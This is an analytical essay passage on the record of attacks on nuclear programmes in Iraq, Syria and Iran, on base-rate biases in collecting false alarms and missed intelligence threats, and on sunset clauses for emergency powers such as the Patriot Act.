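The raid's defenders reply that Saddam wanted a bomb long before Israel attacked. Using captured Iraqi records, Hal Brands and David Palkki found in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) that he had hoped since the late 1970s to use nuclear weapons as cover for a conventional war against Israel. On this evidence, Begin was right to worry about Saddam's intentions. France also never rebuilt the reactor, and Dick Cheney, as defence secretary, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making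 the 1991 Gulf War easier.

These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid, but he started his secret programme after it. By 1991 Iraq was probably a few years from a bomb, and it failed to get one because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which nobody in Israel could have planned on in 1981. Without the raid, Iraq might have got plutonium from Osirak sooner, or inspectors and French engineers might have kept the reactor harmless. We cannot tell from the records which would have happened.

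### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the desert of eastern Syria. In April 2008 American officials said publicly that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and well suited to making plutonium. The intelligence agencies were highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant to extract the plutonium.

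Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor. President Bush writes in his memoir that he refused because he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say it had a weapons programme. The agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but, four years after the invasion of Iraq, would not say with the same confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Israel judged that a secret reactor with no power lines was enough evidence to attack. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

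Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has shown that it tried to rebuild. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could deny that there was anything worth avenging. He also depended on North Korea for the design and had no large nuclear industry. After 2011 he was fighting a civil war, and jihadists held the area for a time. The raid looks like the clearest success of its kind, though the war also helps explain why Syria has not built a bomb since.

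### Iran, June 2025

Iran had been enriching uranium for years and by 2025 had more than 400 kg at 60% purity, a short step from the roughly 90% normally used in weapons. It denied wanting a bomb. American agencies and the IAEA held that it had halted work on a warhead in 2003, but Israel maintained that it had secretly continued important parts of that work.

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and commanders. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran, if not stopped, could produce a weapon "in a very short time", perhaps a year or a few months. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike* contrasts this with the American view that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised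 one. In June, when reporters asked President Trump about her testimony, he replied, "She's wrong", according to *A war based on a lie*, a Popular Information newsletter article critical of the war.

Netanyahu's estimate of how soon Iran could make a bomb was close to the American one. Two sources told Reuters that US agencies had believed before June 2025 that Iran could probably make a bomb in three to six months if it chose to (*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, The Straits Times). Netanyahu and the US agencies disagreed about Iran's intentions. Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons, but Israel has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge this.

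On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. Trump said that the strikes had obliterated the programme, but an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency appeared to undercut his claim, as Defense One (2026) recalled. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, called the damage "severe" but not total and thought that enrichment could resume within months, according to The Bulwark. American analysts later estimated that Iran would need nine to twelve months to make a bomb, about six months longer than before.

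### The reasons for the 2026 war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed Khamenei on the first day. The White House described the war as a campaign to remove an "imminent nuclear threat". On 4 March Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon if the United States had not struck within two weeks.

His own agencies had reached a different conclusion. In a written statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee for a hearing on 18 March, Gabbard wrote that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that there had been "no efforts since then" to rebuild it. She left this out when she read her statement aloud. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) reports that she told Senator Mark Warner she had skipped some passages because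 time was running long. When Senator Jon Ossoff questioned her, she confirmed that the written finding was the agencies' assessment, according to Zeale.

Gabbard's spoken version was milder towards the president. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she said that before the war Iran "was trying to recover" from the damage. In their published assessment, the agencies judged that Iran had been intending to try, as Foreign Policy noted. A government can intend to rebuild without having begun, so the three versions do not flatly contradict each other, though the spoken one is the hardest to reconcile with the written one. None of them supports the claim that Iran was two weeks from a bomb.

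Officials gave other reasons too. Hindustan Times' *Trump's Case for War with Iran Faces Growing Scrutiny*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* article, covers most of them:

- Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said in February that Iran was probably a week from having bomb-making material. A week is roughly how long the last stage of enrichment might take. But Iran appeared to have no working plant in which to do it, would have had to recover its uranium, very possibly while others were watching, and would still have had to build the bomb.
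- Senior officials said that Iran was developing missiles that could reach America. US agencies had concluded that it could not have dozens of them for at least a decade. Jeffrey Lewis, an outside expert, thought one missile might take two to three years.
- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, stressed Iran's shorter-range missiles, which could deter anyone from stopping a later move towards a bomb.
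- Some officials argued that it was better to strike while Iran's economy and regime were weak.

The last two are coherent arguments for a preventive war. They require only that Iran would become harder to stop with time, not that it was close to a bomb. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said that Iran had fully rebuilt its missile arsenal between the two wars, which gives Rubio's argument some support. Netanyahu also emphasised the uranium that had survived the first attack. In April he said that the American aim of removing it all was "important to us as well", as quoted in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026).

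### The dispute over "imminent"

Rubio also claimed that the United States faced an imminent attack, because Israel was about to strike Iran and Iran would then hit American forces in the region. Officials had at first suggested that Iran might attack on its own initiative, but withdrew this claim within days. Warner, who had attended the secret briefing before the war, said there had been no imminent threat to the United States.

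An Iranian counter-attack may well have been close, but only because an American ally was about to start a war that the United States then joined. Webster's test for pre-emption requires having no other choice of means, and Washington could at least have tried to persuade Israel to wait. If a government can count retaliation for its own side's attack as the imminent threat, almost any preventive war can be called pre-emptive.

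Gabbard avoided the issue by telling senators that only the president could determine what counted as an imminent threat. She repeated this in the House the next day, according to ABC News. Whether a threat is "imminent" is partly a legal and political judgment, but how soon a danger will arrive is a basic part of a threat estimate. In 2002 the agencies had given dates for an Iraqi bomb, and they had a timeline for an Iranian one. Joe Kent, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center under Gabbard, resigned the day before her Senate testimony and wrote that Iran posed no imminent threat.

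### A departure from the estimate

Several writers argue that in 2026 the agencies were right about Iran and the president did not rely on them, the reverse of what happened in Iraq. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, attributes the failure at each stage to the president's decisions. In Safehouse Briefing's *Signals to Watch* (2026) he calls the problem "permission capture", meaning that sound intelligence reaches the president but loses influence because he prefers advisers and foreign leaders who tell him he can act. Harris, in *Настоящий провал разведки в Иране*, a Russian translation of his article in *The Atlantic*, adds that the agencies had warned that Iran would probably attack its Gulf neighbours and try to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and had doubted that the war would bring down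 the regime. According to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, the CIA had warned that hardliners might replace Khamenei, and its director reportedly called plans for regime change "farcical".

Trump's words fit this account, since he said on 17 March that Iran had been two weeks from a weapon "in my opinion". A president may reject his agencies' estimate, because agencies can be wrong, but he then needs other evidence. The administration shared none with lawmakers on the nuclear claims.

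Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* argues that the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, which found that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, rested on a change of definition. The estimate did exclude Iran's declared enrichment from what it called a weapons programme, so readers could easily be too reassured by it. But the *New York Times* reported at the time that the new finding followed the discovery of notes from Iranian military officials complaining about the halt. Critics of the agencies are right that a country with a large stock of 60% uranium is dangerous even if it has not decided to build a bomb, but that does not mean a bomb is two weeks away.

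The agencies' judgement about rebuilding remains unproved. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first Israeli attack, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day but never did. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that even the plant's exact location is unconfirmed. The IAEA said in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned" about the site, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A hidden plant could yet make the written finding look too confident, but it would not show that Trump had known of one. What he was told in private before the war is still secret, and Gabbard declined to discuss it.

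### What the attacks on Iran achieved and cost

By May 2026, after two months of war, American agencies had not changed their estimate that Iran needed nine to twelve months to build a bomb. By this measure, the second campaign, which had concentrated on Iran's leaders, forces and arms industry, had not set the programme back any further. Rubio argued that destroying Iran's air defences would make it easier to stop a later rush to build a weapon, and the former inspector David Albright thought that killing nuclear scientists had destroyed know-how that Iran would struggle to replace. Both effects may be real, and some assessments within the US government differ from the main estimate.

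The attacks also ended most inspections. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. Iran suspended cooperation that July, agreed a framework for inspections in September and declared it void in November. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes the latest IAEA report, in which inspectors could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. They had seen only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, and Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out diversion to weapons. Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it.

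The war has done a lot of other damage. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) reports that American and Israeli strikes killed thousands of Iranian civilians, including between 150 and 175 people, most of them children, at an elementary school. Iran hit back at targets across the Gulf, including data centres, and the fighting drew in more than a dozen countries. Iran also choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and crude oil, which was about $67 a barrel before the war, had passed $100 several times by mid-March. A truce in April ended the heaviest fighting but not the war.

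In November, US intelligence estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, though officials called the figure uncertain (Hindustan Times, *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*). Trump said that month, "We won." In *The Iran War* (2026), the military lawyer Michael Schmitt argues instead that the United States has won nearly every engagement but is losing the war.

### Counting the attacks

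In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann assembled cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Comparing pairs of countries year by year, they found that this was more likely when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies differed sharply. The expected downsides of an attack seemed to make little difference. The study suggests that fear of the particular rival drives the decision more than the prospects of success.

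Their second paper, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examines whether attacks work. They reviewed the known attacks in war and peace, including the Allied raids on Norwegian heavy water and the bombing of Iraq, and compared each programme's progress with what would probably have happened otherwise. Some attacks delayed a programme, though usually not by much, and others made little difference.

A statistical average would not settle whether attacks work, because there have been few of them and several happened during wars that changed much else. Governments also tend to attack the programmes that frighten them most, which may be the most determined ones, so a simple comparison with programmes left alone could make attacks look less effective than they are. It could also make them look more effective if governments hold back when a target is too well hidden to hit. Kreps and Fuhrmann's judgment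 of each case still depends on a guess about what would have happened without the attack, as does the argument over Osirak.

### Finding the target, buying time and the rival's answer

Osirak and the Syrian reactor were single buildings above ground, and Israel knew where they were. A strike is much less promising when the attacker does not know what it has missed. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. In Iran the attackers knew the main plants well, partly because inspectors had been reporting on them, but Iran could move or bury the uranium. Because of the bombing, the outside world then lost much of its knowledge of what remained. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm in September over a site at Pickaxe Mountain, which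 Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

How long a strike delays a nuclear programme depends on what the rival has to replace. Iraq and Syria relied on foreigners for their reactors and could not easily get new ones. Iran makes its own centrifuges, and its engineers know how to use them.

Estimates such as "nine to twelve months" can also mislead, because they measure how long a bomb would take once a government decides to build it. A simple sum makes the difference clear:

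date of the bomb = date of the decision + time needed to build it

The 2025 strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, from roughly four and a half months to ten and a half. If Iran would otherwise have made that decision in five years' time, it would have had a bomb after 64.5 months. If the attacks make its leaders decide after one year instead, they will have one after 22.5 months, three and a half years sooner. If Iran was about to decide anyway, the strikes delayed the bomb by the full six months. An attacker can bomb again when it detects that a country has started building a weapon, as Israel and the United States might, but it has to detect this in time and accept the harm of each new war.

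The largest uncertainty is therefore how the rival will react. Assad had a way to save face and a civil war to fight. Saddam responded to the strike on Osirak by building in secret. For years, Ali Khamenei stopped short of ordering a weapon. US agencies believe his son and successor, Mojtaba, is more interested in having one, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*.

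## Threats that were missed, and the bias in collecting false alarms

Historians keep returning to the German bomb, the internment of Japanese Americans, the missile gap and the invasion of Iraq because in each case the threat proved absent or much smaller than officials had said. Cases chosen for that outcome cannot show that urgent warnings are usually false, though reading about one after another could easily give that impression.

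### What a list of mistakes leaves out

Suppose governments receive 100 warnings of catastrophe over several decades, and 20 of them are real. They take drastic action on 50 of the warnings, including 15 of the real ones.

| | Threat real | Threat not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic action | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| No drastic action | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

In the example, governments took drastic action on 50 warnings, and 35 of those warnings (70%) were false. A historian who collects only the mistaken actions will find the 35 cases but can't work out the 70% from them, because the list leaves out the 15 warnings that were real. If 45 of the 50 had been real, the list would hold five cases, and all five would still be false alarms.

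The list also omits the five real warnings that governments ignored. Those appear in books about intelligence failures, whose readers could just as easily conclude that governments never listen. Hardly anyone writes about the 45 false warnings that officials sensibly ignored. The hundred warnings also exclude threats that nobody warned of.

Successful action makes the record look even worse. Suppose that in 10 of the 15 real cases the action removes the danger, and people assume the danger was never there. Then 45 of the 50 actions look mistaken, or 90% instead of 70%. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) quotes Avi Shlaim, a scholar of the Middle East, on how this can happen in war. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because he has lost surprise, the prediction looks wrong, and people trust the analysts less. Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence*, "A non-event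 attracts no attention." Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2008) suggests that most people would never have noticed if the police had arrested the leader of the 11 September hijackers and his comrades months beforehand.

The best-known false alarms were not successes recorded by mistake, because the evidence against them goes beyond the absence of a disaster. Investigators read the German physicists' papers, photographed the Soviet missile sites and searched Iraq, and Hawaii served as a comparison for internment. A success is most likely to be mistaken for a false alarm when nobody can check whether the threat was real.

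### Threats that officials missed

Several of the worst surprises of the past century followed reassuring estimates.

| Threat | What officials expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | An attack, most likely in Southeast Asia or the Philippines | Japan also struck Pearl Harbor and killed about 2,400 Americans |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949 |
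| Egypt and Syria, 1973 | A "low" or "lower than low" probability of war | They attacked Israel on 6 October |
| Iraqi bomb, before 1991 | Many years away | Inspectors found a large secret programme |
| Soviet biological weapons | Some cheating on the treaty that banned them | The Soviets employed tens of thousands of people on them |
| Al-Qaeda, 2001 | A large attack, probably abroad | Hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in the United States |
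| COVID-19, January 2020 | A low immediate risk to the American public | About 15 million excess deaths worldwide by the end of 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate |

The Soviet bomb is almost the reverse of the missile gap, because the CIA expected the threat later than it came. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the agency's analytical office. In October 1946 the office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, after further analysis, it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, which was more precise but less accurate. It repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

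The office had evidence that should have worried it. From late 1946, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers showed some of it going to a known uranium plant. The analysts calculated that this much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they set the figure aside because prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had too little uranium. In fact, the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

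The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had help from spies and knew that a bomb would work. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, surprised Washington again. Forecasters have often underestimated progress in AI too, though for other reasons.

The same office judged that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury thinks later research supports that judgment. The office was wrong about Soviet capabilities but right about Soviet intentions, so neither "too complacent" nor "too alarmed" describes it well.

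Before Pearl Harbor the Americans could read Japan's diplomatic messages and knew that war was close. On 27 November 1941 the navy sent its Pacific commanders a war warning that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the likely targets. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 history is still the standard account, argued that the signs pointing to Hawaii were lost among many others that pointed elsewhere.

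### Yom Kippur and the cost of an earlier alarm

The Yom Kippur War of 1973 is the best example of a miss that grew partly out of an earlier alarm. That spring, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, threatened war, as he had several times before. David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, took the danger seriously, but no attack came. According to a note in Betts's article, based on a letter or conversation with the scholar Michael Handel, Elazar complained that he had lost credibility and so could not argue effectively against the intelligence officers in October, when he was right.

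The threat behind the spring alarm may have been real. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, writes that negotiations had "seemingly averted" an Egyptian attack in May. If they did, Elazar lost his credibility over a warning that was correct when he gave it, and his case belongs among the ten misfiled successes in the worked example.

Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could cripple Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This view was called "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the Israeli government's inquiry into the war, found that it had become obsolete but that officers still interpreted everything in terms of it. They took an unprecedented massing of troops to be an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. Keinon reports in *Protocols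 show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an officer was reprimanded for warning of a Syrian attack. At about 4.30 on the morning of 6 October, the head of military intelligence finally reported that war would start at six that evening, but it started at two in the afternoon.

American analysts did no better, although on 29 September the CIA had circulated a detailed report of a Syrian plan to assault the Israeli-held Golan Heights. On the day of the attack, the CIA said in a bulletin that neither side seemed bent on starting a war. Penney does not think the analysts ignored the evidence. Sadat had bluffed before, the manoeuvres did resemble earlier ones, and it seemed irrational for him to start a war he expected to lose. But he expected to gain politically from it, and he did. The CIA had seen this possibility in May, when it estimated that if Egypt attacked, it would do so in spite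 of the military consequences.

Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* reports that an intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, concluded in September that war was imminent. The agency gradually came to agree, but its rules barred it from issuing finished assessments, and the CIA was sceptical when she briefed it on 4 October.

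The Agranat Commission also held that, on the facts he had, Elazar should have recommended calling up some reserves at the start of that week, and many more by the morning of 5 October, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. Under the decision rule in the first section, a modest probability of war was enough to justify calling up reserves, because a call-up does far less harm than being overrun.

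### Secret weapons, hijackers and a virus

Before the Gulf War, Western governments knew little of Iraq's secret enrichment work. In *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, Pollack recalls seeing CIA technical analysts conclude that Saddam was much further from a bomb than later inspections showed. CIA director Robert Gates admitted to Congress that the agencies had also misjudged Saddam's intentions (Los Angeles Times, *Why the U.S. Didn't Know*).

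The Soviet biological weapons programme involved both a false alarm in Moscow and a missed threat in the West. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them. The Soviets then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least in part because they believed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat. The Americans had in fact ended their own. American officials suspected a breach after anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the Soviets blamed bad meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. The West learned the programme's scale only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

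American intelligence warned forcefully of al-Qaeda throughout the summer of 2001, but the government did not know where or how the attack would come, or who would carry it out. It could have had some of the names, because the CIA knew of two of the hijackers but failed to put them on a watchlist in time. The CIA's *Reflections on Readings 911* points out that the official inquiry described missed opportunities like this one but never used the phrase "intelligence failure".

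Governments had more time to respond to COVID-19, and most wasted it. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. In mid-January the World Health Organization (WHO) said that early investigations had found no clear evidence that the virus passed between people. Its emergency committee split over declaring an international emergency on 22 and 23 January, and the WHO declared one on 30 January. An independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month. The 2009 swine flu had proved milder than officials feared and left governments with vaccines they did not need, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had accused the WHO of spreading unjustified alarm. That history gave officials a reason to hesitate in 2020, though it is hard to prove that it influenced them.

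### Threats that shrank because people acted

In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Year 2000 bug. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost in the United States alone at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong when the date changed.

Many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued more carefully that much of the spending had been unnecessary, because countries and organisations that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. Defenders of the spending reply that countries such as Italy and Russia relied less on computers and ran software that its makers had already repaired. Engineers had also found and fixed real faults in testing, though a few got through, including one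 at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield that gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

Both sides can be partly right. Banks and telephone companies had good reason to repair their systems, but checking every minor machine looks excessive. Every heavily computerised country took some action, so we can't settle the matter by comparing them with one that did nothing.

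The evidence on ozone is much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica that no model had predicted, so the original alarm had been too mild. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases and later to end it. A NASA-led team estimated in 2009 that without controls the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. United Nations scientists now expect most of the layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

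Few people think ozone loss was a false alarm, because scientists can measure the gases and the hole still opens every Antarctic spring. The year 2000 computer bug left no such lasting evidence. The ozone treaty was also gradual, and governments tightened it as the evidence improved.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried people told him that war was coming, and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right about 96% of the time, but he was useless as a source of warning because he missed both wars.

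Given the same evidence, a government can set a higher or lower threshold for acting. The figures below extend the earlier example of 100 warnings, 20 of which were real.

| Standard of evidence | Warnings acted on | False alarms among them | Real warnings ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| As before | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| Loose | 80 | 61 | 1 |

Which standard is best depends on how much harm each error does. If ignoring a real warning does ten times as much harm as acting on a false one, the strict standard causes 121 units of harm (11 missed threats × 10, plus 11 false alarms), the middle one 85 and the loose one 71. If it does only twice as much harm, the figures are 33, 45 and 63, and the strict standard is best. A country should therefore require less evidence to call up reservists than to invade. RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) similarly says that pre-emptive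 war requires better intelligence than strengthening one's own defences.

Better evidence reduces both false alarms and missed threats. If inspections exposed 20 of the 35 false alarms before anyone acted, the middle standard would produce 15 false alarms and still ignore only five real warnings. Without new evidence, an agency can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

Agencies seldom weigh missed threats against false alarms calmly. According to RAND, a surprise attack brings a large inquiry, while an exaggerated warning has rarely brought one, so analysts learn to stress the danger. Policymakers usually push the other way, because they don't like hearing that their policies will fail. On Iraq, policymakers were even more pessimistic than the analysts, so nobody pushed back as usual. RAND says Iraq may be the first false warning in history to receive the scrutiny normally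 reserved for a disaster. The commission on internment gave an earlier false warning similar scrutiny in the 1980s, but four decades after the event.

The misses of 1991 and 2001 both pushed analysts toward overestimating the threat in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. In September 1991 the CIA set up a Nonproliferation Center, and the journalist Gareth Porter argues that its structure and culture encouraged staff to assume that the countries they studied were building weapons. A commentary from OODA Loop (2004) lists later embarrassments, including India's nuclear tests, a North Korean three-stage missile and 11 September, and concludes that the analysts overcorrected. RFE/RL reported that Laurence Silberman, who had helped lead the inquiry into the Iraq estimate, also traced the error partly to assumptions from the Gulf War.

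The analysts were right to conclude from 1991 that Saddam could hide a programme, but they should not have held on to that conclusion when searches found nothing. DeWitt had reacted similarly to Pearl Harbor. False alarms can also lead officials to underestimate later threats. American officials underestimated Soviet missiles for years after the missile gap turned out not to exist, and in 2007, after the mistake over Iraq, the agencies would not say with confidence that Syria's reactor was part of a weapons programme.

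### Betts on why failures cannot be abolished

Betts argued in 1978 that no reorganisation would end intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, people read it through what they already believe, and reforms decay once the shock that prompted them has passed. Leaders also dismiss estimates that turn out to be correct, so an intelligence failure is often a policy failure. Betts blamed major failures of warning mainly on leaders' psychology and much less on analysts overlooking data.

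He thought the usual remedies were impractical or created new problems. An agency that always reports the worst case will miss little, but its customers will stop listening, as Elazar's colleagues did. Appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view can help, until everyone learns to discount the objections as part of that person's job.

Dujmovic (2007), reviewing Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports that Betts thinks it possible to be wrong for the right reasons. Betts does allow for modest improvement. For example, he would have a generalist known for unusual thinking argue in every major estimate that things are about to change. His reason, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), is that experts usually predict better but "in unusual situations the nonexpert may do better".

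Betts's argument can become an excuse, because a particular failure may be avoidable even if some failures are bound to happen. British analysts made better estimates of Soviet missiles from much the same material, and the Agranat Commission found that the head of Israeli intelligence had held back means of collecting intelligence that might have revealed more. But Betts is persuasive about the danger of relying too much on warning. Israeli intelligence had promised the army that it would always give enough notice to call up the reserves. The army therefore made no detailed plan for holding off Egypt and Syria with its regular forces alone, which is roughly what it had to do on 6 October.

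### Which lessons survive

A list of false alarms can still show how an estimate goes wrong, even if the list is not a representative sample. The records show that Iraq analysts built one inference on another without carrying forward the doubts, and that a rule demanding proof of absence can keep a project going after the reason for it has gone. Some of the patterns in false alarms also occur in missed threats. Israeli officers explained away troop movements in 1973, and the CIA set aside the calcium from Bitterfeld, much as DeWitt explained away the lack of sabotage. Because this habit appears in both kinds of error, it cannot be a product of choosing only false alarms.

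For the same reason, an official cannot use a collection of false alarms to tell whether he is overreacting to a threat or missing one. Suppose that in 80% of false alarms, the people giving the warning stood to gain from action. This is useful only if the share among real warnings is much lower. It may not be, since consultants made a great deal of money from the Year 2000 bug, which was real. Urgency, secrecy and patchy evidence are also weak signs of a false alarm, because real threats usually come with them too.

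The cases can't show how often alarms are false. To find that out, someone would have to record every serious warning of a given kind when it was made, including the ones governments ignored, and then track how each turned out. Many of the warnings that matter most stay secret for decades, and the few that become public early are often ones that somebody has already decided to act on.

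## Emergency powers, expiry dates and other checks

Officials cannot tell in advance which alarms are false, so it matters a great deal whether a drastic measure ends once the evidence no longer supports it. In the earlier cases, such measures seldom ended promptly. The army kept Japanese Americans off the West Coast for two and a half years after Midway, and Congress left the authorization for the Iraq war in force for 21 years after the Survey Group reported that there were no weapons. Legislatures and courts have tried several ways to prevent such delays, with very uneven results.

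### Expiry dates

Without a sunset clause, opponents of a law need a majority to repeal it. With one, its supporters need a majority to keep it.

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Of the other two, one allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to the next, and the other, section 215, let the FBI demand business records. Congress kept renewing both, along with a 2004 power to watch "lone wolf" suspects who had no known links to a group.

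Section 215 is the best example of an expiry date working as intended. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using the section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never permitted the collection. Congress had to act because the section was about to expire on 1 June. It lapsed for a day, and Congress then restored it in a law that ended the agency's bulk collection.

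The three powers finally lapsed on 15 March 2020, without Congress having concluded that the threat had passed. Investigators could still use them in cases already under way. The House and Senate had each passed a renewal, but the versions differed, and the House dropped the matter after President Trump, who was angry about the FBI's surveillance of one of his former campaign advisers, threatened a veto.

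A useful law with an expiry date can also lapse because of a political dispute. Congress let the legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks expire in October 2025, during a government shutdown, and restored them in November. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, warned that they were due to expire again on 30 September 2026.

Britain passed its Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, with a two-year limit and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. MPs could only keep or reject the temporary provisions as a whole. They voted to keep them by 330 to 24 that September and by 484 to 76 the following March. Most of the Act expired in March 2022. But ministers had imposed the lockdowns, the most drastic measure of the pandemic, mainly under a 1984 public health law, which these votes did not cover.

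Short terms offer no protection if renewal becomes routine. From 2001, British police could search people without suspicion in areas that a senior officer had designated for up to 28 days. London's police renewed the designation continuously for years. In the year to March 2010, police searched more than 100,000 people under the power and arrested none of them for terrorism. The power ended in 2010, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it.

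Few researchers have measured how often sunset clauses lead to repeal, and the best figures concern American state agencies rather than emergency powers. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that 36 states had adopted sunset laws for their agencies between 1976 and 1981, and that a dozen had since repealed or suspended them, partly because of the work the reviews required. Texas, which kept its system, has abolished a few dozen bodies outright in several hundred reviews. Many of these were minor boards, so the figures may be a poor guide to what happens when police or spies want to keep a power. Two of the sixteen Patriot Act provisions with sunset clauses lapsed, after eighteen years.

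Expiry dates do sometimes end emergency powers. In 2007 Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing two powers from the country's 2001 anti-terrorism law, one of which let police arrest people to prevent an attack. Parliament brought both back in 2013. Critics of sunset clauses argue that an expiry date can help a harsh law pass, because hesitant legislators tell themselves it is temporary.

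### Emergencies that renew every year

According to Little in History.com, a Senate committee found in 1973 that four outdated national emergencies were still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended those four. Under the Act, a president must announce an emergency publicly, and it expires after a year unless he renews it.

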